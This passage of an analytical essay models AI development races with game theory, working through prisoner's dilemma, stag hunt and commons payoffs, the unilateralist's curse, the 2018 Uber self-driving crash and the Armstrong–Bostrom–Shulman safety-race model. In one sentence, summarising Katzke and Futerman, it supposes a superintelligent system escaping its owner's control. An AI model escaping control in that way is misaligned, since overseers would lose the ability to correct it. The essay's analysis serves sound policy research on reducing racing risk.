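The value of ψ determines whether both sides would prefer that both had paused. Each gets 1 − ψ if both pause and 2 − 2ψ if both race, so mutual racing is worse for both only if ψ is above 1. In that case, a side would give up a unit of its own capability to take a unit away from its rival. Catalini and colleagues assume only that ψ is positive.

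Their formula also has no term for a shared disaster, although they discuss misalignment as an existential danger. Suppose each side that races reduces both payoffs by r, which is the extra chance of disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. Racing now changes a side's own payoff by 1 − r, so both race if r is below 1. Both would be better off pausing if

2 − 2ψ − 2r < 1 − ψ, which simplifies to r > (1 − ψ)/2

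and the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r lies between (1 − ψ)/2 and 1.

| ψ | r | Both pause | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | zero-sum |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1.25 | no dilemma, both pause |

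Stronger rivalry lowers the risk at which racing becomes a trap. At ψ = 1, any risk below the upper limit makes racing a trap. The upper limit doesn't depend on ψ, because once r exceeds 1 a side loses more than it gains by racing, whatever its rival does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region" where players race despite expecting a net loss, because letting a rival lead would be worse. In the row with ψ = 0.5 and r = 0.75, for example, each side gets −0.5 if both race, but would get −0.75 if it let the other race alone.

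*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes instead that racing is generally not worth it even for a purely self-interested actor, which means that r in the formula is above 1. The paper considers the objection that if an opponent is already racing, most of the risk will exist anyway. If the first side to race added 1.5 to the expected loss and the second only 0.2, each side would pause if the other paused and race if the other raced, which makes the game a stag hunt. The paper replies that no opponent is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to do so. The disagreement is thus partly about how much danger the second racer adds and partly about how the opponent would respond.

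The analysis so far counts only the racers. At ψ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, both sides get 0.6 by racing and 0.5 by pausing, so they aren't trapped. A third country that bears the same risk and gains nothing loses 0.4. Its loss doesn't make the race Pareto-inferior, because pausing would make both racers worse off. Calling this outcome bad requires a welfare judgement or a principle about imposing risks on others.

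### What "non-malicious" covers

The racers in this example don't want a disaster, but they knowingly risk one for themselves and everyone else, because standard models assume that players know the payoffs. A non-malicious player may still be reckless or negligent. In law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would.

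Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, expects AI developers to be reckless and negligent unless regulation stops them. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. In his view, calling such a risk an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain. He writes that most people fall between innocent and villainous because they are somewhat selfish and willing to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

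In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah argued that the complaint applied to Krueger's preferred word, "structural". He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that people would otherwise expect developers simply to take more care, and overlook the incentives pushing them to take less. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, doubted that "recklessness" would work better, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

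Separating incentives from blame resolves much of this dispute. An explanation based on incentives predicts what someone else would do in the same position, while blame depends on what the particular person knew and what else they could have done. A manager can be at fault for releasing an unsafe system even if any likely successor would have released it too.

Blame can also change the incentives through legal liability. If the law charged each racer 0.3 for endangering outsiders, racing at r = 0.75 would change a side's payoff by 1 − 0.75 − 0.3, or −0.05, and both sides would pause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention liability as one way to alter structural pressure within a country, but point out that no overarching authority can impose it between countries.

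### Actors with the same aims

Removing selfishness altogether would not guarantee a good outcome. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want the common good and differ only in their estimates of whether some act would serve it. Any one of them can carry out the act alone. If it is in fact harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

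1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is biased, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and one release was enough to cause the harm.

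The curse affects actors who reason as if they were alone, which makes it different from a bad equilibrium. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, and their restraint is evidence against the act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the estimated value should be before an actor goes ahead, in a case where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if the estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Since the actors all have the same payoff, none would gain by departing from these thresholds, so the cautious outcome is itself an equilibrium.

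If one of several well-meaning laboratories releases a dangerous model that any of them could have released, an analyst should therefore consider this explanation before blaming competition. Changing the laboratories' payoffs may be unnecessary if they can compare their evidence or agree to defer to a joint judgement. Bostrom and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, but they warn that communication can be burdensome and that sharing the information may itself be the disputed act.

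They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one actor can spoil a good initiative. For example, if a pause required every laboratory's consent, a single laboratory that underestimated the benefits could block it.

The remedy also has a drawback. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle of conformity, which would make people less willing to act alone. The 41 per cent figure applies only to harmful acts. When an act is beneficial, having more people who could do it makes it more likely that someone will, so the net effect depends on how many of the acts are harmful.

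### Treating a company as one player

The models above treat each state or company as a single player with one set of preferences. This can leave out the incentives and decisions of the people inside it. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the fatal Uber crash of 2018 on a brake that engineers had switched off under competitive pressure.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later found that the system detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Restoring its emergency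 braking alone might therefore not have prevented the crash.

Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking by one second, out of concern about false alarms, and had deactivated the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests. The only safeguard left was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and described groups within it that wanted different things. The unit's leaders wanted a smooth demonstration ride for the new chief executive. The product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other road users, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies.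 Some employees had bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said that only a few people had them and that it had ended the practice.

The engineers were relying on the operator around the time Uber went from two operators per car to one. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the cut helped the company double the miles it could log with a single pair of drivers. One engineer told the outlet that a team might not know that another had disabled a feature.

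Suppose a crash requires both the software and the operator to fail, and each independently fails in one dangerous situation out of 100. The chance of a crash is then 1 in 10,000. If one team lets its safeguard get ten times worse, believing the other is intact, it will think it has raised the chance to 1 in 1,000. If both teams do this, the actual chance is 1 in 100. A model with "Uber" as one player can't represent this mistake, because a player in a game knows its own actions.

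The evidence on market pressure is mixed. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators. Competition therefore didn't force Uber to use one. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and restored the Volvo's braking without needing any rival's agreement. But the NTSB also criticized Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process for such tests and the federal government for having no safety standards for them, so other companies testing in Arizona faced the same lack of oversight.

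The incentives also don't settle who was at fault. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email according to which top managers had been warned before the crash about frequent accidents. The chief executive later told employees that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

Treating a company as one player is reasonable if its leaders know what its teams are doing and can enforce their decisions, or if the question is only how rivals react to what it does in public. To explain why a particular safeguard was missing, a modeller usually has to include the company's teams as players. The choice of players also affects which remedies the model can identify. A game between companies can show the value of liability or an industry agreement, but it can't show that a company should stop paying bonuses for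 speed or tell its engineers when it removes an operator.

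## Choosing the payoffs: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or commons

Once a modeller has chosen the players, the payoffs determine which game they are in. Some writers on the AI race see a prisoner's dilemma and others a stag hunt, though many of them could accept the same basic model and differ only about the numbers in it.

### One template, two games

Two developers each choose Safe or Fast without seeing the other's choice. They compete for a prize worth 10. If both make the same choice they tie, and each gets 5. If only one goes Fast, it wins the whole prize. Any Fast play, by one developer or both, brings a disaster with probability p. The disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer L. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

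| | B plays Safe | B plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 5, 5 | −pL, 10(1 − p) − pL |
| **A plays Fast** | 10(1 − p) − pL, −pL | 5(1 − p) − pL, 5(1 − p) − pL |

If B plays Safe, A does better by going Fast when

10(1 − p) − pL > 5, which simplifies to p < 5/(10 + L)

If B goes Fast, A always does better by going Fast too, because the danger exists either way and going Fast gives A a share of the prize. Both developers prefer mutual Safe to mutual Fast whenever p is above zero. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 5/(10 + L) and a stag hunt when p is above it.

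If each developer's loss from the disaster equals the value of the prize (L = 10), the threshold is 25 per cent. If the loss is nine times the value of the prize (L = 90), the threshold is 5 per cent. Two analysts who agree that racing carries a 10 per cent risk can therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing, because one thinks the disaster would be much worse.

Above the threshold, a developer should play Safe only if its confidence that the other will too is at least

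5(1 − p) / [p(5 + L)]

With L = 90, this is 82 per cent at p = 6 per cent, 47 per cent at p = 10 per cent and 21 per cent at p = 20 per cent. Just above the threshold, the stag hunt has almost the same practical result as a prisoner's dilemma unless the developers trust each other a great deal.

Dafoe suggests that in models of racing, "safety" should mean the part of safety that performance does not already reward. Competition encourages the rest, since customers often pay for safety. Carmakers advertise crash protection, and an AI company would lose business if its product regularly deleted users' files. In the template, then, all developers do the safety work that helps sell the product. Safe developers also do safety work that doesn't, and p is the extra risk from leaving that work out.

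How much safety work goes unrewarded depends on the industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is.

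The template also assumes that going Fast alone guarantees victory. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, drop this assumption. In their model, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each pays an expected cost c. Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

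(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. If c is larger than this expected gain, the countries are in a coordination game with the payoff order of a stag hunt.

The template is roughly the case where x = 0, except that its disaster also destroys the prize. Raising x lowers the threshold considerably. If going Fast alone gave a developer only a 60 per cent chance of winning, its expected share of the prize would be 6 instead of 10, and with L = 90 the threshold would fall from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no first-mover advantage, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and the market's response to it. Someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs evidence that cutting safety work produces a lead and that the lead is valuable,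 as well as an estimate of the risk.

### When a second Fast project adds risk

So far the risk has been the same whether one developer goes Fast or two do. This could be right if only the winner's system is dangerous. But if each project can cause a disaster of its own, a second one adds to the risk. For example, if each Fast project independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster with two projects is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

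With L = 90, a developer facing a Fast rival gets −9 from playing Safe and 5 × 0.81 − 0.19 × 90 = −13.05 from playing Fast, so Safe is now the better reply. Safe was already the better reply to a Safe rival, by 5 to 0. Safe is therefore dominant, and the dilemma disappears.

The table shows how the game changes with the two risks when L = 90.

| Risk with one Fast | Risk with two | Both Safe | Both Fast | Fast alone | Safe alone | Game |
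|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5 | 3.1 | 8 | −1.8 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | −4.5 | 0 | −9 | stag hunt |
| 10% | 19% | 5 | −13.05 | 0 | −9 | Safe is dominant |
| 4% | 15% | 5 | −9.25 | 6 | −3.6 | chicken |

The last row is a game of chicken. Each developer wants to go Fast if the other is Safe, but would rather go Safe than have both go Fast. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, each with one developer Fast and the other Safe. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but that conclusion depends on keeping c fixed, which they list as a limitation. Chicken can arise when a second racer more than doubles the risk, for instance because two close rivals cut more corners than a lone racer would.

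Independent risks also make the game a stag hunt for only a very narrow range of p. Fast stops being the best reply to Safe at p = 5/(10 + L), as before, and stops being the best reply to Fast at p = 5/(5 + L). With L = 90, these thresholds are 5 per cent and 5.3 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the first, a stag hunt between the two, and above the second Safe is dominant. Anyone who calls the race a stag hunt when a disaster would be very harmful is therefore assuming that the second racer adds much less danger than the first.

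### Ten developers and a shared cost

With more developers, the dilemma can become a tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten developers each decide whether to release a risky system. Each release earns its developer 1 and causes harm of 3, which all ten share equally. A developer's share of the harm from its own release is 0.3, so releasing makes it 0.7 better off whatever the others do. All ten therefore release, and each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2, when each would have had 0 if none had released.

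A developer that holds back alone gets −2.7, because it still bears its share of the harm from the other nine releases. If a group held back together, each member would give up 1 and avoid 0.3 of harm for every member of the group, so a pact among four would leave its members better off even if the other six kept releasing. Each of the four would still gain 0.7 by quietly leaving.

The number of developers determines how much of the harm from its own release each one bears. With only two, each would bear 1.5, more than the 1 it would gain, so neither would release. With four or more, each would bear less than it gained, so all of them would release.

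Who bears the harm also matters. Askell and colleagues compare unsafe AI to pollution, which harms people outside the industry. If outsiders bore 2.5 of the 3 units of harm from each release, each of the ten developers would bear 0.05 per release. If all ten released, each would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and would not want to stop, although the ten releases would do 25 units of harm to outsiders.

Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If one Fast project is enough to make restraint pointless, a developer among ten has to trust all nine others. Even if each is independently 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all nine do is only 63 per cent.

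### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, opens with two writers who think the race can't be stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because of the incentive to break out and the fear that others would. The incentive suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but fear alone can cause a race in a stag hunt. Hunter Ash, the other writer, says deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

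The post answers Ash with a model close to the template. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. Building against a rival that refrains is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)W − pD > 0, or p < W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom reaches 10 per cent. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent would be right only if doom were only as bad as winning is good.

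With the same ratio of nine to one, the template's threshold was 5 per cent. The thresholds differ because Safe developers in the template still share the prize, while developers who pause in the post's model get nothing. When the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent, an agreement to develop AI more carefully could be stable, but an agreement to stop would not be. People who argue about whether "cooperation" is possible should say which kind of agreement they mean.

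The post is also right that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival. But how bad losing is still affects how much trust a stag hunt requires. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, W = 10 and D = 90. If losing to a rival has a payoff of −10, a side should refrain when it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other will too. If the payoff is −40, it needs to be 67 per cent confident. A government that dreads a rival's victory may therefore race even in a stag hunt.

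If the winner gains more than the loser loses, a low enough risk turns the post's game into deadlock, where both sides prefer a race to a pause. For example, if the loser loses only 2 and the risk is 2 per cent, each side expects about 2.1 from mutual racing and 0 from a pause.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was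 finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. The few people controlling it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state that understood these dangers would not build ASI if it believed its rival wouldn't.

Their payoff table doesn't match this description. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, a state gets 2 for cooperating with a defector and only 1 for defecting too, which makes cooperation dominant. Swapping the two numbers in each off-diagonal cell produces the game they describe.

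Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. They say a state concerned with survival would build. By the same reasoning, it would refrain only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China wouldn't build. Making both outcomes ten times worse wouldn't change that threshold, because each choice risks one of them.

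Their other dangers could lower this figure. If war and domestic upheaval raised the risk of building from 10 to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The argument for loose verification therefore depends on how the danger of building compares with the danger of being left behind. In a later set of RAND models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), cumulative existential and systemic risks can also create conditions for cooperation.

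### A leader and a laggard

The models above mostly treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, let one state be ahead. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk if that state wins. (Models with continuous safety levels come in the next section.) Four variables determine the result:

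- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability.
- W, how much more a safe win is worth than a safe loss, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, on the same scale. It can exceed 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

Let s be the safety of racing (0.85 here), and let r be the chance that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice. The state should pause against a rival that pauses if

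C ≥ rW(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ rsW(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

where B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed racing buys. For two evenly matched states, r is one half and the formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | Both race if C is below | Either outcome is stable | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
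| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three regions Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Trust is the stag hunt. Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma when the states are equal, but it also covers other cases when they are unequal. For example, at Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races too.

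A fourth world, Subversion, appears when the lead is larger. At Δ = 0.2 and C = 2, with the other values unchanged, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It pauses because it has a good chance of winning without taking the risk. The laggard then races, since this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause doesn't help, because the leader's pause is what gives the laggard a reason to race.

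The 15 per cent figure has weak support. The paper bases it on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which the surveys didn't measure. Changing the figure also changes the speed gained by racing, because the formula for B uses the same number. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, lowering the risk from 15 to 5 per cent raises the lower threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 2.9.

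The paper's "moratorium" is also closer to the template's Safe than to a ban. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so even when both pause, one of them eventually develops a safe ASI and takes the prize. The model is therefore of little use for analysing an agreement never to build ASI, or to wait indefinitely.

Finally, the result depends heavily on C. Someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as a safe win is good would place equal states in Safe Harmony in every row of the table. Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates, which in their model implies that governments put the cost much lower. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising.

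### Which remedy fits which game

| Game | Why the players race | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or commons | racing pays whatever the others do | penalties, or an agreement that someone can enforce |
| Stag hunt | each fears that the other will race | assurance, mainly through verification |
| Safe is dominant | they don't, if they know the payoffs | none |
| Deadlock | they prefer racing to mutual restraint | none for the players; protecting outsiders requires penalties |

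The template can be used to calculate how large a penalty has to be. At p = 2 per cent and L = 90, a developer gains 3 by going Fast against a Safe rival and 4.9 against a Fast one. If going Fast always drew a fine of 4, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which a developer would choose Safe only if it thought its rival was at least 47 per cent likely to do the same. A fine above 4.9 would make Safe dominant. In the commons example, a charge of just over 0.7 per release would be enough.

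Liability that applies only after a disaster has to be far larger. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster, an expected penalty of 4.9 requires a payment of 245, more than 24 times the value of the prize. Few companies could pay that, and Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to disasters whose cost exceeds what they could pay. This is a reason to prefer penalising unsafe conduct before anything goes wrong. If the game is repeated and rivals can retaliate later, that retaliation can also act as a penalty.

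Assurance, by contrast, leaves the payoffs unchanged. Katzke and Futerman explain that under verification each state would still race if the other did, but neither has reason to start because the other would notice. Abraham and colleagues also recommend verification and shared information about the risks. Companies can offer some assurance themselves. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment that, if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

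Verification carries its own risk, since inspectors may learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for ASI because a project would need enormous data centres that rivals can already observe, but they acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change this.

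A regulator who doesn't know which game the developers are in can plan for the prisoner's dilemma, since Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves it would also solve a stag hunt, while the reverse isn't true. In the template with a fixed risk, a fine of 5 (half the prize) makes Safe dominant at every value of p above zero if every developer who goes Fast is sure to be fined. If the regulator catches only half of them, the fine has to be 10, so the fine needed also depends on how reliably the regulator can verify what developers do.

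## Solving a one-shot race between developers

In the games so far, each developer chose between two actions, Safe and Fast. Real developers can choose any amount of safety work in between, and some are more able than others. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models both features. Researchers still extend the model, and it is simple enough to solve by hand.

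### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

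A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If m is 0.5, this gain is larger than any difference in ability between teams, and if m is 10, it rarely changes who wins.

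Because the scale runs from disaster to the team's own success, enmity (e) is the loss from a rival winning divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to the team's own success. If a team values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −90, then e is 10/100, or 0.1. Bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity in this model if they fear disaster enough.

### When no team knows its capability

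Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all teams choose the same safety level s. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε.

- **Gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival's capability lies in the narrow band that the cut allows the team to overtake. The figure is the same for any number of teams. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. The expected gain is therefore εse/m.
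- **Loss.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, so se/m = 1/n, which gives

s = m/(en)

or full safety if m is at least en. With two teams and e = 1, safety is 0.5 at m = 1 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. At m = 1.5 the risk is 25 per cent, and from m = 2 upwards it is zero.

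The equilibrium at m = 1 is Pareto-inferior. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both were fully safe, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Equal cuts in safety add risk without improving either team's chance of winning. This establishes claim (a) for these numbers. Testing claim (b) would require a comparison with the teams' situation before the race, which the model doesn't include.

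Full safety is not stable, however. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.82, it wins two races in three and its expected payoff is 0.54, while its rival's falls to 0.33. The rival's best reply is 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and they converge on 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar step-by-step decline. The decline here stops well short of zero because a reckless winner rarely benefits from winning. Even against a rival that takes no precautions, a team does best with safety of one third, so recklessness is not a dominant strategy, unlike defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

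### When teams know more

Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. With two teams, suppose each sets its safety at a fixed multiple k of its capability, so that its score is (1 − k)x. Lowering safety by ε now overtakes a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher, which happens with probability ε/((1 − k)m). Overtaking is worth kxe. The cost is ε times the chance of winning anyway, x/m. Setting the two equal gives k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams the same method gives

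s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a disaster risk of

1 − nm/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1))

when m is below ne − e + 1, and (ne − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)mⁿ) when it is above.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to accept safety just below s − Δ, so it could expect at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It prefers not to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader therefore chooses exactly that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. The average gap is m/(n + 1), so the disaster risk is

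1 − m/(e(n + 1))

when m is below e. When m is above e, the leader is sometimes fully safe, and the formula gains the term (m − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)mⁿ).

With two teams and e = 1, the risks are:

| m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that doesn't know its own capability has an average chance of winning, so it has more to lose by being careless than a team that knows it is weak. Strong teams have to take risks too, because weaker teams narrow the gap in scores by taking risks. At m = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same level every team chose without information.

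When information is public, weak teams can see that they can't catch up, but the top two can also see when they are close, which is dangerous. When information is private, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and that quickly becomes unlikely as m rises. Two teams are more often close than both weak, so at high m the risk falls much more slowly under public information.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case resembled AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's developers fall somewhere between the other two cases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the capabilities they deploy are public, while their internal ones are often private.

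The table doesn't show that secrecy is generally safer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The teams in their model also can't respond to what they learn about each other's safety. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms respond over time, later information leads them to push the technology further.

Public information also affects who would want an agreement on full safety. At e = 1, the laggard gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so full safety benefits only the leader. It is still a Pareto improvement, but a laggard that knows its position has no self-interested reason to sign. At any lower e, both developers gain from full safety.

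### When more teams help

Adding teams usually increases the risk. Without information, each team becomes less likely to win and so has less reason to protect the value of winning. With public information, the top two teams tend to be closer together. At m = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent without information and from 67 to 83 per cent with public information.

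Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At e = 0.5 and m = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, but at m = 2 it raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent. For this value of e, adding teams helps only where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent, so this is a weak argument for more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

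### Sharing the prize and changing enmity

The model assumes that the winner takes the whole prize, although losers also benefit when e is below 1. Suppose two teams with e = 1 make a binding agreement that a successful winner keeps 0.8 of the prize and gives the other team 0.2. Losing to a successful rival is then worth a quarter as much as winning, equivalent to e = 0.75. Without information and at m = 1, the risk falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

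*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public-information case to analyse a commitment of this kind, in which AI firms would agree in advance to share extreme profits. Sharing profits reduces enmity only to the extent that the loser's losses would be financial. A state that fears a rival's military power would still have nearly the same reason to race.

The table below shows how enmity affects the risk with two teams at m = 1.

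| e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

At e = 0.1, which could mean that a disaster is nine times as bad as success is good, the risk under private information is still 39 per cent, because a team that became much safer would lose to weaker teams that take even more risk. Public information is much safer here because the laggard has little reason to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a related conclusion about states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

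Because e is capped at 1, no team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could hate each other more than this, but they exclude that case. For two teams without information, the derivation still works above 1. At e = 1.5 and m = 1, the risk is 67 per cent, and both teams would still gain from full safety. At e = 2, a rival's success is as bad for a team as its own success is good, so each team's expected payoff is zero at any common level of safety. The race is then no longer Pareto-inferior for the teams, regardless of the danger to everyone else.

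Using one number for both rivalry and the severity of a disaster can make it unclear which one produces a result. Roussel and colleagues avoid this by giving loss of control a separate penalty. Anyone who uses the simpler model should explain their choice of e, since building trust and publicizing the danger would both lower it, by different means.

### Adding luck

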